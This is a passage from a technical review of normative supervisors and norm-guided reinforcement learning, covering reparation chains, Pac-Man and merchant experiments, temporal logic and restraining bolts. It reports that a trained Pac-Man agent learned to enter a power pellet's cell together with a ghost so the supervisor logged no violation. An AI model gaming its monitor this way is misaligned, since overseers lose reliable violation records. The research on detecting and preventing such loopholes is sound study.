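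They also offer a proof that no other cases exist. Pac-Man can always stand still, so a deadlock requires ghosts close enough to rule out standing still as well as every exit. One ghost can do this in a dead end, and two can do it in a corridor. According to the proof, two ghosts cannot block every exit when there are three or four.

This last step assumes that each ghost blocks only one way out, which is true where corridors are one cell wide but not in open space. Suppose Pac-Man can go north, east or south. A scared ghost directly to the north rules out going north and standing still. A second ghost diagonally to the southeast is next to both the east and south cells, so the supervisor's cautious definition of eating rules out both of those moves too. The reports contained no such case, but a tester using a more open maze should expect some.

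Pac-Man can also eat a forbidden ghost without the supervisor recording a violation. In an early batch of 100 games under a "vegetarian" norm base, which protects only the blue ghost, he ate one blue ghost and the supervisor did not record it. He and the ghost had entered a power pellet's cell at the same time. The ghost was not yet scared when the supervisor checked the move, but the game made it scared before determining which of the two was eaten. A fallback duty would not have come into force either, because the information available to the supervisor did not show that Pac-Man was about to eat a ghost. Testers therefore need to compare the supervisor's log with what happened in the game.

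The dissertation includes one batch test of how the supervisor chooses between bad moves. The test adds a second prohibition that covers only the blue ghost, so that eating the blue ghost breaks more rules than eating the orange one. Over 1,000 games, Pac-Man ate 34 orange ghosts and 2 blue ones, compared with 20 orange and 23 blue when the norms treated the two alike. Both times he ate the blue ghost, it had caught him in the dead end, where he had no orange ghost to choose instead.

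In a further test in the dissertation, Pac-Man must eat the orange ghost whenever it is in range, and this duty ranks above the ban. The dissertation reports 0.034 orange ghosts eaten per game, which is probably a misprint. The same figure appears in the table for the previous test, and the average score of 1,343.5 is almost identical to the 1,343.8 of the vegetarian agent, which ate 0.79 orange ghosts per game.

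### The duty to stand still

The only fallback duty in the 2022 paper is to stand still when eating a ghost. It is a separate rule in the paper, but as a chain it would be ¬eat ⊗ Stop. Like the duty to murder gently in Forrester's paradox, it governs how the violation happens and does not make up for it.

Neufeld and colleagues tested the fallback duty on a single state from the log of an earlier vegan game. One scared ghost is directly east of Pac-Man, and the other is just around a corner to the northwest. He can go west, go east or stop, and each counts as eating a ghost. Under the vegan norm base, the supervisor returned all three moves as equally bad. After the researchers added the fallback duty, it returned only Stop, because going west or east would now break two norms instead of one.

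The worked example shows that a fallback duty can improve the supervisor's recommendation. It doesn't show how often this happens during play, or whether the supervisor recommends the right move in other positions. Neufeld and colleagues chose a worked example because scores and numbers of ghosts eaten would not easily reveal the effect. But a batch test could have counted how often Pac-Man stood still when he could not avoid a violation. The hungry agent ate 43 ghosts in its 1,000 vegan games, so a batch of that size would have contained dozens of relevant moves.

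The rules printed in the 2022 paper also do not produce the reported result. The two that matter are

scared, in_north_range, O(North) ⇒_O eat

eat ⇒_O Stop

LesserEvil tests a move by assuming a duty to make it. If it assumes a duty to go north, the first rule yields a *duty* to eat the ghost. The second rule applies only if Pac-Man *has eaten* the ghost, and none of the printed rules can establish that he has. SPINdle would therefore discard the fallback for every move, and the moves would still tie.

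The dissertation includes the missing "strategy" rule, O(North) →_C eat. The one-action rules also matter because they make a duty to go east or west conflict with the duty to stop. Neufeld works through a small example with both kinds of rule, then presents the same logged state with the same output. The program that produced the output therefore probably contained the additional rules, which the 2022 paper left out. The code, which Neufeld and colleagues released on GitHub, is the definitive record.

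### Permissions after a violation

Two other norm bases in the 2022 paper respond to a violation by relaxing the ban. Under the "all-or-nothing" version, once Pac-Man has eaten one ghost, he may eat any ghost for the rest of the game. Under the "switch" version, he may afterwards eat only ghosts of the same colour. To implement this, the supervisor keeps a record of past violations from one move to the next, and a defeater uses that record to cancel the ban:

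violated ⇝_O eat

Over 1,000 games, the all-or-nothing agent committed 55 violations and ate 97 ghosts. The switch agent committed 57 violations and ate 68 ghosts, so in 11 games it used its new permission to eat a second ghost.

Neufeld and colleagues noticed that both agents broke the ban more often than the ordinary vegan agent, which ate 43 ghosts. They suggest that the extra rewards available after a first violation influenced the learning module, which led Pac-Man into more situations where he could not avoid eating a ghost. If so, a permission of this kind makes the violation that triggers it more likely.

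The evidence for this explanation is weak. Each figure comes from one batch, and two batches with the same underlying rate would often differ by about ten violations, not much less than the gaps of 12 and 14 here. The explanation also requires the agent to learn while the norms are in force. The 2021 paper places the supervisor in the control loop of an agent that has finished training, and a fixed policy cannot respond to new rewards. The 2022 paper does not explain how the later rewards would have reached the learner.

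These permissions are not repairs. A fallback duty requires a further action from the agent while the original duty stays in force. Under ¬eat ⊗ Stop, eating a second ghost would be a second violation, and Pac-Man would have to stand still again. Under the all-or-nothing norms, the first violation lifts the ban, so without making amends he can eat three more ghosts for up to 600 more points and commit no further violations. Counting only violations would therefore make this agent look better behaved than it was, because the count would omit 42 of the ghosts it ate.

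A permission can also prevent a repair from applying. If a norm base combined the chain ¬eat ⊗ Stop with the all-or-nothing permission, Pac-Man would no longer have a duty not to eat ghosts after the first ghost. He could not violate that duty, so the duty to stand still would never come into force. If the fallback were instead written as the separate rule eat ⇒_O Stop, it would still apply, and he would have to stand still even while eating a ghost that he was allowed to eat.

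### Forcing the violation

Testing a fallback duty is slow when violations occur only by chance. The merchant game avoids this delay because its map forces the merchant through a dangerous area. In the dissertation's test, the supervised merchant unloaded its goods there when bandits attacked, then went around the second dangerous area. This run used the redesigned supervisor, so it is evidence that the violation count can handle a fallback duty, but it covers only one path through one small map.

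Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2024), in *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, force the violation. Their example is a drone that carries hazardous material to a hospital in high wind. Each move has a 70% chance of succeeding; otherwise the drone slips in another direction. The drone has a duty to reach a checkpoint on its next move with a probability of at least 70%. If it slips north towards a playground, it acquires a duty to return to its starting point with a probability of at least 60%, so that it can try again. They made the drone move north, then verified the second duty from its new state with a model checker, a program that tests whether a formula holds in a model of a system. Their general method is to find the states that would result from violating the primary duty and check the fallback duty from each one.

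In their logic, unlike in defeasible deontic logic, an agent ought to bring something about if its best strategy, judged by expected reward, guarantees it. They created the drone's first duty by placing a high reward at the checkpoint. The check therefore confirms that a reward-maximising drone would head back to the start, but not that an independent rulebook requires it to. A supervisor's norms do not depend on rewards, so a tester would have to check separately which duty the logic derives and which moves the supervisor returns.

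The same method can test a three-link chain in Pac-Man. The following design is a proposal that nobody appears to have run. The norm is

¬eat ⊗ Stop ⊗ spare_blue

so Pac-Man must not eat a ghost; failing that, he must stand still; and failing that, he must at least move away from the blue ghost. The tester unfolds the chain faithfully into three rules, as for the crossing norm, and uses the redesigned supervisor. Pac-Man starts in a corridor with a scared blue ghost in the next cell to the east and a scared orange ghost in the next cell to the west. Going west counts as sparing the blue ghost.

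Ordinary play would never reach the third link, because Pac-Man can always stand still and the supervisor would always make him do so. The tester has to force the second violation by deleting Stop from the list of moves sent to the supervisor. The correct results are:

| Condition | Moves offered | Moves the supervisor should return | Duties these leave unfulfilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| First duty impossible | Stop, West, East | Stop | ¬eat |
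| First two impossible | West, East | West | ¬eat, Stop |
| All three impossible | East | East | ¬eat, Stop, spare_blue |
| A permission cancels the ban | Stop, West, East | all three | none |
| An exception cancels only the duty to stop | Stop, West, East | all three | ¬eat |

The last two rows test whether the rules behave like a chain. If the drafter had left the earlier duties out of the fallbacks' conditions, the supervisor would return only Stop in the fourth row, and Stop and West in the fifth.

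For each row, the tester should check the duties SPINdle derives as well as the moves the supervisor returns, because a faulty norm base can still produce the right move. In the third row, for example, East is the only move on offer, so the supervisor will return it even if the norm base contains no fallbacks. The tester can also reverse the last two links. The supervisor should then return West instead of Stop when Pac-Man cannot avoid eating a ghost but all three moves are on offer.

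The tester should repeat the cases in other corridors and with the ghosts swapped, and add positions with a safe way out, where no fallback duty should come into force. Neufeld notes that anyone can resubmit a logged violation to the existing supervisor and reproduce its conclusions, so the positions in which the hungry agent ate 43 ghosts could serve as the first test cases.

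## Training an agent to respect fallback duties

A supervisor attached after training checks only the agent's next action, so it cannot help the agent avoid problems further ahead. Once Neufeld's self-driving car has followed the one-way road to the private road, it cannot avoid breaking a regulation. If the road were two-way, the supervisor would still make the car turn round and find another way.

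The mistake happened earlier, at the junction where the car turned towards the private road. The turn was legal, so the supervisor didn't remove it. The policy preferred it because the car had trained without norms, so the turn's Q-value included the time saved by driving through the private road. The supervisor later removed the option of driving through but left the Q-value unchanged. If the policy depends only on the current state, a car that turns back will make the same turn the next time it reaches the junction.

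### Removing forbidden actions during training

One remedy is to run the supervisor during training too, so that the agent practises with the actions it will have later. Neufeld tried this in the dissertation and gave it up after tests in Pac-Man.

When the agent then played without the supervisor in the miniature maze, it ate 0.478 ghosts per game, compared with 0.851 after ordinary training. Its Q-values had all started at zero, and those of the forbidden actions stayed at zero because the agent never tried them. Every move subtracts a point, so permitted actions can have negative values, and a forbidden action could then look like the best choice.

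With the supervisor on, the agent still ate 0.138 ghosts per game, and the supervisor recorded none of them. The agent had learned to enter the power pellet's cell at the same moment as the ghost, which the supervisor does not count as a violation. After Neufeld forbade Pac-Man to enter that cell, the supervised agent ate no ghosts and won 81.2% of its games.

Another problem appeared in the full-sized maze. When scared ghosts trapped Pac-Man during training, the supervisor had to let him eat one, which earned him 200 points. The "hungry" agent therefore still learned to hunt ghosts, and it ate about 1.5 per game when it played without the supervisor.

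### Adding a second objective

Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, leaves every action available during training and penalises the agent for breaking norms. This method, *norm-guided reinforcement learning*, adds a second reward function to the one for the task:

R_N(s, a) = p if action *a* breaks a norm in state *s*, and 0 otherwise

The penalty *p* is a fixed negative number. The supervisor determines which actions incur it, so the designer does not have to list them by hand.

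The result depends on what counts as breaking a norm. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), a thesis on agents that follow norms, counts an obligation as violated if the agent's knowledge base does not establish that it was fulfilled, but a prohibition as violated only if the knowledge base establishes the forbidden fact. Penalties based on this definition would punish the agent for lacking information about whether it fulfilled an obligation, but not for lacking information about whether it broke a prohibition.

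The agent learns a separate Q-value for each reward function. The *normative value* of an action, Q_N(s, a), estimates the total discounted penalties that will follow from it. At each step, the agent keeps only the actions with the highest normative value, then picks the one with the highest task value, so a higher task value never outweighs a lower normative value.

This lets the car plan ahead. Suppose that γ = 0.9, the penalty for a violation is −1, and turning towards the private road will force the car to break a regulation five steps later. The turn then has a normative value of −0.9⁵, or about −0.59. A public route with no violations has a value of 0, so the car takes that route from the start.

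Neufeld proves that a policy that is *maximally compliant* for one negative penalty is maximally compliant for all of them. A policy is maximally compliant if no other policy has a higher normative value from any state. A normative value is an expected sum of discounted penalties, so changing the penalty from −1 to −10 multiplies every normative value by ten and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

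The theorem requires the same penalty for every non-compliant step and applies to ranking policies by normative value alone. Neufeld also tested a version that multiplies the normative value by a weight and adds it to the task value. In that version, the size of the penalty matters unless the designer adjusts the weight to match. Eating a ghost earns 200 points, so a weighted penalty of 100 would not deter Pac-Man, but one of 300 would.

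In the miniature maze, both versions learned the same policy. Each agent trained for 9,000 games and played 1,000 more:

| Training | Supervisor during play | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | off | 68.5% | 442 | 0.851 |
| Task only | on | 46.6% | 25 | 0 |
| Norm-guided | off | 82.0% | 434 | 0.142 |
| Norm-guided | on | 86.3% | 448 | 0.001 |

Norm-guided training recovered the performance lost by using the supervisor alone. But without the supervisor, the agent still ate 142 ghosts, when it could have eaten none by leaving the power pellet alone. The theorem describes the best possible policy but does not guarantee that training will find it.

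In the full-sized maze, where the agent estimates values from a few features, ranking norms strictly above the task failed completely. Pac-Man stayed in his starting cell, where he ran no risk of eating a ghost. The weighted version played, and ate 34 ghosts in 1,000 games without the supervisor and 21 with it. An agent trained only for the task ate 43 with the supervisor. The difference between 34 and 43 could be due to chance, but the drop to 21 probably isn't.

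### The merchant under attack

An agent does not learn to follow fallback duties from a single fixed penalty. Neufeld showed this with the merchant game, in which the merchant must stay out of dangerous areas and, if attacked in one, negotiate by unloading its goods. The merchant earns rewards for the wood and ore it gathers and delivers, and each move must bring it closer to the market, so it cannot retreat. Fighting and unloading both end an attack, but trying to escape often fails.

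After training with the fixed penalty, the merchant took the right route. It entered the first dangerous area, which it could not avoid, and went around the second, although crossing it would have earned more. But when bandits attacked in the first area, it fought instead of unloading its goods. Fighting breaks both duties and unloading breaks only the duty to stay out of danger, but each counts as one non-compliant step and incurs the same penalty. The two actions therefore had equal normative values, and the merchant chose the one that let it keep its goods.

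Neufeld's 2024 paper adds the violation count, the number of duties an action leaves unfulfilled, as a tie-breaker. The agent now chooses in three stages:

1. It keeps the actions with the highest normative value.
2. Among these, it keeps the ones with the lowest violation count.
3. Among these, it picks the one with the highest task value.

The theorem prover provides the count in the same run that determines the penalty. With this change, the merchant followed the same route and unloaded its goods when attacked.

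Neufeld then changed the map to include four dangerous areas. The merchant could enter the second one or go around it, but going around would force it through two more. The merchant entered the second area and unloaded its goods each time bandits attacked. An agent that always chose the action with the fewest immediate violations would have gone around and broken the norm more often in total. The procedure therefore puts normative value before the violation count.

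The evidence for violation counting in these experiments consists of the paths the merchant learned on small maps. Neufeld reports no success rates over repeated training runs, and the only fallback duty tested has a single link.

The merchant's choice on the changed map also depends on distance, because the agent discounts later penalties. Suppose each area requires one non-compliant step, each such step has a penalty of 1, and γ = 0.9. If the two later areas lie three and six steps beyond the second, going around leads to a discounted penalty of 0.9³ + 0.9⁶, or about 1.26, which is worse than a penalty of 1 now. If they lie seven and ten steps beyond it, the discounted penalty is about 0.83, so the merchant would go around and commit two violations to avoid one.

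Neufeld recommends combining norm-guided training with the supervisor, which gave the best Pac-Man results, but on the changed map the supervisor could override what the merchant had learned. If the norm base forbade the action of entering a dangerous area, the supervisor would remove that action whenever a compliant one existed, and the merchant would have to pass through the two later areas. The 2024 norm base avoids this because it forbids *being* in danger, and the merchant violates that norm only once it is inside. For the same reason, a supervisor using that norm base could not stop an untrained merchant from entering a dangerous area.

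### When the values do not tie

The violation count matters only if the normative values are equal. Suppose that unloading takes the merchant slightly longer, so that there is a 0.2 chance of one further non-compliant step, in which it breaks one duty. This is an invented variation on the game. With a penalty of −1 and γ = 0.9, the normative value of unloading is

−1 + 0.9 × 0.2 × (−1) = −1.18

Fighting ends the matter at once and has a value of −1. The agent discards unloading at the first stage, before comparing violation counts, and fights. Any chance of a further non-compliant step, however small, would have the same effect. Learned values are also only estimates, so two actions that should tie may differ slightly.

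The underlying problem is that normative value measures how often the agent breaks the norms, not how many duties it breaks each time. Neufeld proves that a maximally compliant policy minimises the "expected non-compliance count". The paper describes this as an expected count of violations, but the formula adds one for each non-compliant step, even if the agent breaks three duties in it.

An alternative is to make the penalty proportional to the violation count. In the example, this gives:

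| Action | Duties broken now | Value with fixed penalty | Value with proportional penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unload | 1 | −1.18 | −1.18 |
| Fight | 2 | −1 | −2 |

The agent now unloads. Even if the further step were certain, unloading would have a value of −1.9 and still beat fighting.

The same difference affects reparation chains. Suppose a delivery robot that cannot wait must either rush across one crossing or signal at two. Ignoring discounting, rushing has the lower total under a fixed penalty because it involves one non-compliant step instead of two. Under proportional penalties, rushing has a penalty of 3 because it breaks all three duties in wait ⊗ signal ⊗ slow, while signalling twice has a total penalty of 2.

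Neufeld considered graded penalties and objected that they bring back the problem of choosing their sizes. They may work in simple cases, but in a complex environment it is hard to predict how penalties of different sizes will affect behaviour.

The objection is weaker against penalties proportional to the count. Multiplying them all by the same number still leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, as Neufeld argued for the fixed penalty, and the designer doesn't have to tune them because the norm base determines their ratios. But those ratios may be wrong, since the count treats all duties as equally serious and gives more weight to norms with many fallbacks. During training, these distortions affect the agent's whole route as well as its choice in a deadlock.

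### Proportional penalties in Pac-Man

In *Normative Compliance in Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Schiehl (2023) trained a Pac-Man agent with proportional penalties. Like norm-guided training, the method ranks the normative objective above the task, but it adds a *tolerance*, so any action whose normative value is within a set distance of the best one remains a candidate. The method also works with neural networks, which can handle environments too large for a table of Q-values.

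One test checked whether the agent had learned a fallback duty. Pac-Man started between two power pellets, with an orange ghost on one side and a blue ghost on the other. The norms required him to be benevolent, which ruled out eating either ghost, but if he was not benevolent, he had to eat the orange one. The maze contained no food, so he could not win. When all five moves were available, he stood still in every test game and let the ghosts kill him. When he could only go east or west, which forced a violation, he always went east and ate the orange ghost.

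The agent had learned to follow the fallback duty only when it could not fulfill the primary one. Like the supervisor, this kind of training rules out the fallback whenever the agent can fulfill the primary duty, even if the fallback would compensate for the violation. To train an agent to treat the primary duty and the fallback as acceptable alternatives, a designer would have to cancel the penalty for violations that the agent repairs.

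Schiehl also measured performance in the miniature maze. The figures below are averages over five agents of each type, each of which trained for 19,000 games and played 1,000 more without a supervisor:

| Agent | Games won | Ghosts eaten in 1,000 games |
|---|---|---|
| Table, task only | 81.8% | 586 |
| Table, with norms | 95.5% | 37 |
| Neural network, task only | 94.5% | 993 |
| Neural network, with norms | 95.0% | 1.2 |

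The norms helped the table-based agent win. Schiehl suggests that the agent learned from the penalties to avoid ghosts altogether, which also kept it from being eaten.

The neural network with norms failed in the full-sized maze, and its violations increased during training. After 9,000 training games, it won 3% of its test games and ate 1,188 ghosts in 1,000 games, more than the 1,080 eaten by the network trained only for the task. That network won only 17.1% of its games, so part of the problem was learning to play in this maze, even without norms. Schiehl lacked the computing time to try many other network designs and settings.

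The tolerance for the neural network's normative objective, which rose from 0.1 to 1 during training, may have contributed. By the end, the agent could accept an action expected to cause one extra violation if that action was also expected to earn more points. But the same setting worked in the miniature maze, so it can't be the full explanation.

A tolerance could also fix the tie-breaker in the merchant example. With a tolerance of 0.2, values of −1.18 and −1 would count as tied, and breaking the tie by violation count would lead the agent to unload. But an action with a 0.2 chance of a needless violation on the next step has a value of −0.18, so it would also tie with a perfectly safe one.

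### Computing the verdicts in advance

Running a theorem prover at every step slows training. In the full-sized maze, training and testing Schiehl's network with norms took about a day, compared with less than two hours for the task-only network. Calls to the supervisor accounted for part of the difference.

The normative filter in Neufeld's 2024 paper, the table of violation counts computed in advance, removes these calls. The agent looks up the count at each step and can derive the fixed penalty from it as well. For the merchant, this cut training time by about 99.5%:

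| Training episodes | Time with the supervisor | Time with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 732.62 ms | 3.34 ms |
| 3,000 | 4,541.65 ms | 20.85 ms |

The times may be in seconds rather than milliseconds. As printed, each episode with the filter would take about 7 microseconds, which is very little time to cross the whole map. Neufeld also describes the 484 milliseconds spent building the table as very minor compared with the 729 saved over 500 episodes, which makes more sense if the saving was 729 seconds. The percentage is the same either way.

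The filter also fixes a fault in violation counting. When the agent learns the counts during training, every count starts at zero, so an action it has never tried in a state looks compliant. According to Neufeld's dissertation, this could be a problem in large environments, where training may not reach every state. The filter covers such states as long as their labels are in the table. It doesn't correct the normative values, which the agent still has to learn by experience. A change in the norms also requires a new table and retraining.

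Because the table doubles in size with each extra label, it is practical only for norms that mention few labels. The merchant's norms mention only two, "at_danger" and "attacked", which makes four combinations per action. Pac-Man's norms depend on positions, so they need many more. A maze of 15 cells with one ghost needs 15 labels for Pac-Man's position, 15 for the ghost's, and one for whether the ghost is scared, or 31 in total. With five actions, the full table would need about 10.7 billion runs of the prover. At 1.1 milliseconds each, SPINdle's average in the earlier Pac-Man tests, that would take more than four months.

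Nearly all of these combinations are impossible, since Pac-Man cannot be in two cells at once. If he and the ghost each occupy one cell, only 15 × 15 × 2 = 450 remain, and computing those would take a few seconds. Neufeld mentions leaving out the impossible combinations but does not do so. To leave them out, the designer would have to know in advance which combinations can occur, whereas the supervisor needs only the labels of the current state.

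## Repairs that fall due later

Many repairs take time. A driver, for example, usually has weeks to pay a fine. Suppose the town gives the delivery robot a slower fallback. If the robot does not wait at the crossing, it must report this at its depot before its shift ends. The chain is wait ⊗ report, with a deadline on the second duty. The depot may be far away, so the repair takes a series of actions, most of them ordinary driving.

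The supervisor evaluates one action in one state, so it cannot assess such a series. Norm-guided training, which relies on the same evaluations, also does not account for temporal norms, as Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan conceded in 2024.

### Storing the violation as a fact

When the robot fails to wait, the supervisor can derive a duty to report. One step later the robot has left the crossing, the facts no longer mention it, and the duty is gone. The obvious remedy is to store the violation as a lasting fact, as the Pac-Man tests did for permissions, and to write the fallback as

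owes_report ⇒_O report

The supervisor must store the violation and not just the conduct. Otherwise, a robot that drove on in an emergency would also have to report, even though it had violated nothing. The supervisor must also delete the stored violation once the robot has reported.

The duty now survives, but it falls due at every step. Away from the depot, every action leaves it unfulfilled, so each gets one extra violation and the supervisor has no reason to prefer the road home. At the depot, it makes the robot report immediately, although the norm allows until the end of the shift. The drafter could add the deadline to the conditions:

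owes_report, shift_over ⇒_O report

This version counts the failure at the right moment, when it is too late to drive anywhere.

Norm-guided training could teach the robot to return in time, but only if the stored fact is part of the state the robot learns from. Otherwise each action has the same Q-value whether or not the robot still has to report. Under the first rule, though, every step before the report already incurs the fixed penalty, so further violations on the way add no penalty. Rushing across the next crossing would even reduce the total penalty, because the robot would reach the depot sooner. The second rule avoids this by imposing the penalty once, at the deadline.

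### The dispute over temporal logic

Linear temporal logic looks better suited to deadlines, because its formulas describe whole runs (sequences of states). G *p* means that *p* holds now and at every later state. F *p* means that *p* holds now or at some later state. *p* U *q* means that *q* holds now or at some later state, and *p* holds until then. Engineers use the logic to verify hardware and software, and researchers in safe reinforcement learning train agents to satisfy its formulas.

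In *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, Governatori argued that it may be unsuitable for real norms. His test case is the fictional privacy act, with A for collecting personal information, B for destroying it unread, C for a court order and D for collecting medical information. He translates a prohibition as "never". Since a permission is the absence of a prohibition, it becomes "at some point":

1. ¬C → (¬A ⊗ B)
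2. C → F A
3. G ¬A → G ¬D
4. F A → F D

In this translation, ¬A ⊗ B means that either nobody ever collects personal information, or somebody collects it and it is destroyed at that point or later.

A firm without a court order collects both personal and medical information, then destroys the personal data. All four formulas are true of this run, so the firm seems to have complied, yet it had no right to collect the medical information. About a dozen legal professionals whom Governatori asked agreed that this was illegal. Formula 3 is still true because it forbids collecting medical information only in runs where nobody ever collects personal information. The firm did collect personal information, which was itself banned, so the ban on collecting medical information doesn't apply.

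Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, replied that the fault lies in the translation. Permission to do something does not mean that anyone will eventually do it. They describe the runs directly instead:

- **Fully compliant:** G(C ∨ (¬A ∧ ¬D))
- **Weakly compliant:** F(¬C ∧ A) ∧ G(¬C ∧ A → F B) ∧ G(¬C → ¬D)
- **Violating:** F(¬C ∧ (D ∨ (A ∧ ¬F B)))

Every run falls into exactly one of these classes, and the firm's run is violating, as it should be.

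These formulas set no deadline for the repair, though Alechina and colleagues remark that a real norm would have one. Without a deadline, as long as the run continues, nobody can establish that the firm has failed to destroy the data. Destroying the data once also settles every earlier collection. That may be reasonable for data, but the same rule would let a driver settle three fines with one payment.

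Governatori had anticipated part of the reply. He acknowledged that he had shown only one formalisation to fail, and that someone could work out the lawful runs first and then write formulas to match. He objected that a human would then already have done the legal reasoning. The formulas above support his objection. The act makes medical collection depend on *permission* to collect personal information, but the formulas mention only the court order, because it happens to be the sole source of that permission. If the legislature added consent as a second source, the drafter would have to revise all three formulas, whereas a defeasible rule base would need one new rule.

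### Why one formula is not enough

Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni proved in *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that no formula of temporal logic can represent an obligation in the way O(p) does. Suppose a formula did, and was true of exactly the runs that comply with the obligation. Its negation would then represent the absence of the obligation, which is a permission. No run can violate a permission, so the negation would be true of every run. A run that complies with the obligation would therefore make both the formula and its negation true, which is impossible.

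It is still possible to describe the compliant runs, as Alechina and colleagues did, and Neufeld and colleagues automated this. Their algorithm runs the theorem prover on every combination of state labels, collects those that involve a violation, and produces a formula that keeps the agent out of them. The prover thus does the legal reasoning that Governatori thought a human would have to do. The number of combinations doubles with each extra label, but the algorithm runs only once, before training.

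This method fails for contrary-to-duty obligations. If the formula requires full compliance, the agent may never break the primary obligation, so the fallback never applies and deleting it changes nothing. If the formula allows weak compliance, fulfilling the fallback is always enough, so deleting the primary obligation usually changes nothing.

The merchant game shows both failures. Under full compliance, the merchant may not enter a dangerous area, so it cannot leave home. Under weak compliance, it walks through both dangerous areas, unloading its goods in each. The normative supervisor produced the intended route, which goes through the first area and around the second. Neufeld and colleagues picked the best paths under the formulas by hand because the software for enforcing the formulas was still in development. The comparison is therefore a worked example and not a test of two trained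 agents.

They consider weak compliance acceptable where the fallback compensates for the violation, as in the privacy act, but not for gentle murder. Even with a compensatory chain, though, nothing is left to make the agent prefer the primary duty.

### Ranking whole runs

The dilemma arises because a run either satisfies a formula or does not. An agent would respect both duties if it preferred fully compliant runs to weakly compliant ones, and weakly compliant runs to violations. *Probabilistic Planning with Prioritized Preferences over Temporal Logic Objectives* (Li, Rahmani and Fu, 2023) provides a language for such rankings. Its main operator, *ordered disjunction*, means "if possible A, and otherwise at least B", where A and B can be temporal formulas. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan describe this work as having a relation similar to Governatori's compensation operator.

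A run that satisfies the *k*th of *n* options, and none before it, has a dissatisfaction score of k/(n + 1). A run that satisfies none scores 1. For a single crossing under wait ⊗ signal ⊗ slow, waiting would score 1/4, signalling 2/4, going slowly 3/4 and rushing 1. Each score is the violation count (0, 1, 2 or 3) plus one, divided by four, so the two measures are equivalent for one chain.

To find a good policy, Li and colleagues turn each formula into an automaton, a machine that reads the run step by step and moves between a fixed number of states. The automata run alongside the environment, and their final states determine which option the run has satisfied. When the agent ends the run, it receives a single reward, which is larger for better options. Li and colleagues prove that the policy with the highest expected reward has the lowest expected dissatisfaction.

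The tests used an 8-by-8 grid with holes that trap the robot, where a move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8. The robot should reach region *b* or, failing that, *a* or *c*. The method's policy was more likely to reach *b* from most starting cells, and less likely to reach *a* or *c*, than a policy that treated all three regions as equally good. Solving such a problem took at most a tenth of a second.

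This is planning from a known model, not learning by trial and error, and the formulas express a user's preferences, not norms. The rewards don't depend on the transition probabilities, so a learning agent could use them too, but Li and colleagues did not try this. As a substitute for ⊗, the method has three weaknesses:

- **Repeated violations.** The score covers the whole run. Suppose the best option is to wait at every crossing and the next best is to wait or signal at every crossing. A robot that has signalled once has lost the best option for good, and can signal at all the remaining crossings without lowering its score further.
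- **Complete failures.** Li and colleagues join several rankings with a prioritised "and", but a run that fails any one of them altogether scores 1. A robot that has irreparably broken a minor norm then has no reason to keep the others. In their second test, an extra hole made one of two goals unreachable from the upper left corner, and the value there fell to zero.
- **Gambling.** With two options, the scores are 1/3, 2/3 and 1. An even chance of fulfilling the primary duty or nothing at all has an expected score of 2/3, the same as certainly fulfilling the fallback.

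### How a normative restraining bolt works

Restraining bolts also use automata, but they impose penalties during the run and can do so repeatedly. Giuseppe De Giacomo and colleagues introduced them in 2019 and named them after the device that keeps droids obedient in *Star Wars*. The original version *rewards* an agent for satisfying temporal formulas. This works badly for conditional norms because an agent satisfies "if there is a tree here, don't cut it" at every step without a tree, so it can collect rewards by wasting time.

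In an example from Neufeld and colleagues, the reward for leaving trees alone would have to exceed 103.1 points to stop a merchant cutting wood. It would also have to stay below 60.0, or the merchant would linger among the bandits to collect it. No reward meets both conditions. Their normative version therefore penalises violations. For the robot that must report to its depot, it would work as follows:

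1. The drafter writes a formula for the *violation*: F(crossing ∧ ¬wait ∧ (¬report U shift_over)). At some point the robot does not wait, and it does not report before the shift ends.
2. A program translates the formula into an automaton with three states: "clear", "owing" and "violated". Failing to wait moves it from clear to owing, and reporting moves it back. If the shift ends while it is in owing, it moves to violated.
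3. The automaton's state becomes part of the agent's state. Being at the market with a report owed and being there with nothing owed now have separate Q-values.
4. When the automaton reaches violated, the agent loses a fixed number of points and the automaton returns to clear, ready for the next violation.

A second automaton penalises the failure to wait itself. With ordinary Q-learning, the robot can learn to drive back and report in time if the penalty for not reporting outweighs the reward lost by taking the detour. Because of discounting, it will tend to put the detour off as long as it safely can.

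The automaton can track only what its states distinguish. A second failure to wait leaves it in the "owing" state, so one report makes up for both violations. If the town wants a report for each violation, the automaton needs a state for every number of reports owed. Similarly, a deadline of seven steps requires a state for each step remaining. For duties to *maintain* something until a deadline, the automaton returns to its previous state after a violation, so the penalty recurs until the agent stops violating the duty.

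### The merchant's penalties

Neufeld and colleagues tested a contrary-to-duty case in the merchant game. They set the penalties by trial and error at 5 points for being in a dangerous area and 120 for not unloading when attacked there. After 5,000 training episodes, the merchant unloaded in the first area and went around the second. If the automaton had not been reset, the merchant would have entered the second area too, because it would already have received the only penalty for being in danger. Their evidence is the path the merchant learned, and they don't report violation rates over repeated runs.

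The 2025 version by Neufeld and colleagues, presented at the AI conference IJCAI, calculates the penalties. It treats each norm as a separate objective and computes the policies that are best for some choice of penalties. It then uses a linear program to find the lowest penalties that make the desired policy the best one. For the same two norms, these were 2.9 and 67.7, a little over half the values found by hand, and the merchant again took the intended route.

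These penalties reflect how tempting it is to violate a norm, not how serious the violation is. The merchant loses its goods by unloading, so the penalty for refusing has to be large. In another test, reaching the market by sunset took priority over avoiding danger, but the penalty was 15.5 for missing the deadline and 57.5 for entering danger. Calculating those two penalties on a small map took about two and a half hours on one processor core with up to 256 GB of memory.

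Separate objectives also correct a fault in norm-guided training, which applies the same fixed penalty whether an agent breaks one duty or three in a single step. The 2025 paper proves that when the norms do not conflict, a maximally compliant policy minimises the discounted number of violations of *each* norm.

Fulfilling the fallback does not cancel the penalty for the primary violation, so these bolts treat every fallback as sub-ideal, as the violation count does. To express compensation, a designer could add a reward equal to the penalty once the agent has made the repair, though nobody appears to have tried this. With γ = 0.9, a 5-point reward received ten steps after the violation is worth only 1.7 at the time of the violation, so the repaired run would remain second best, as ⊗ requires.

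### Fallbacks and deadlines in Pac-Man

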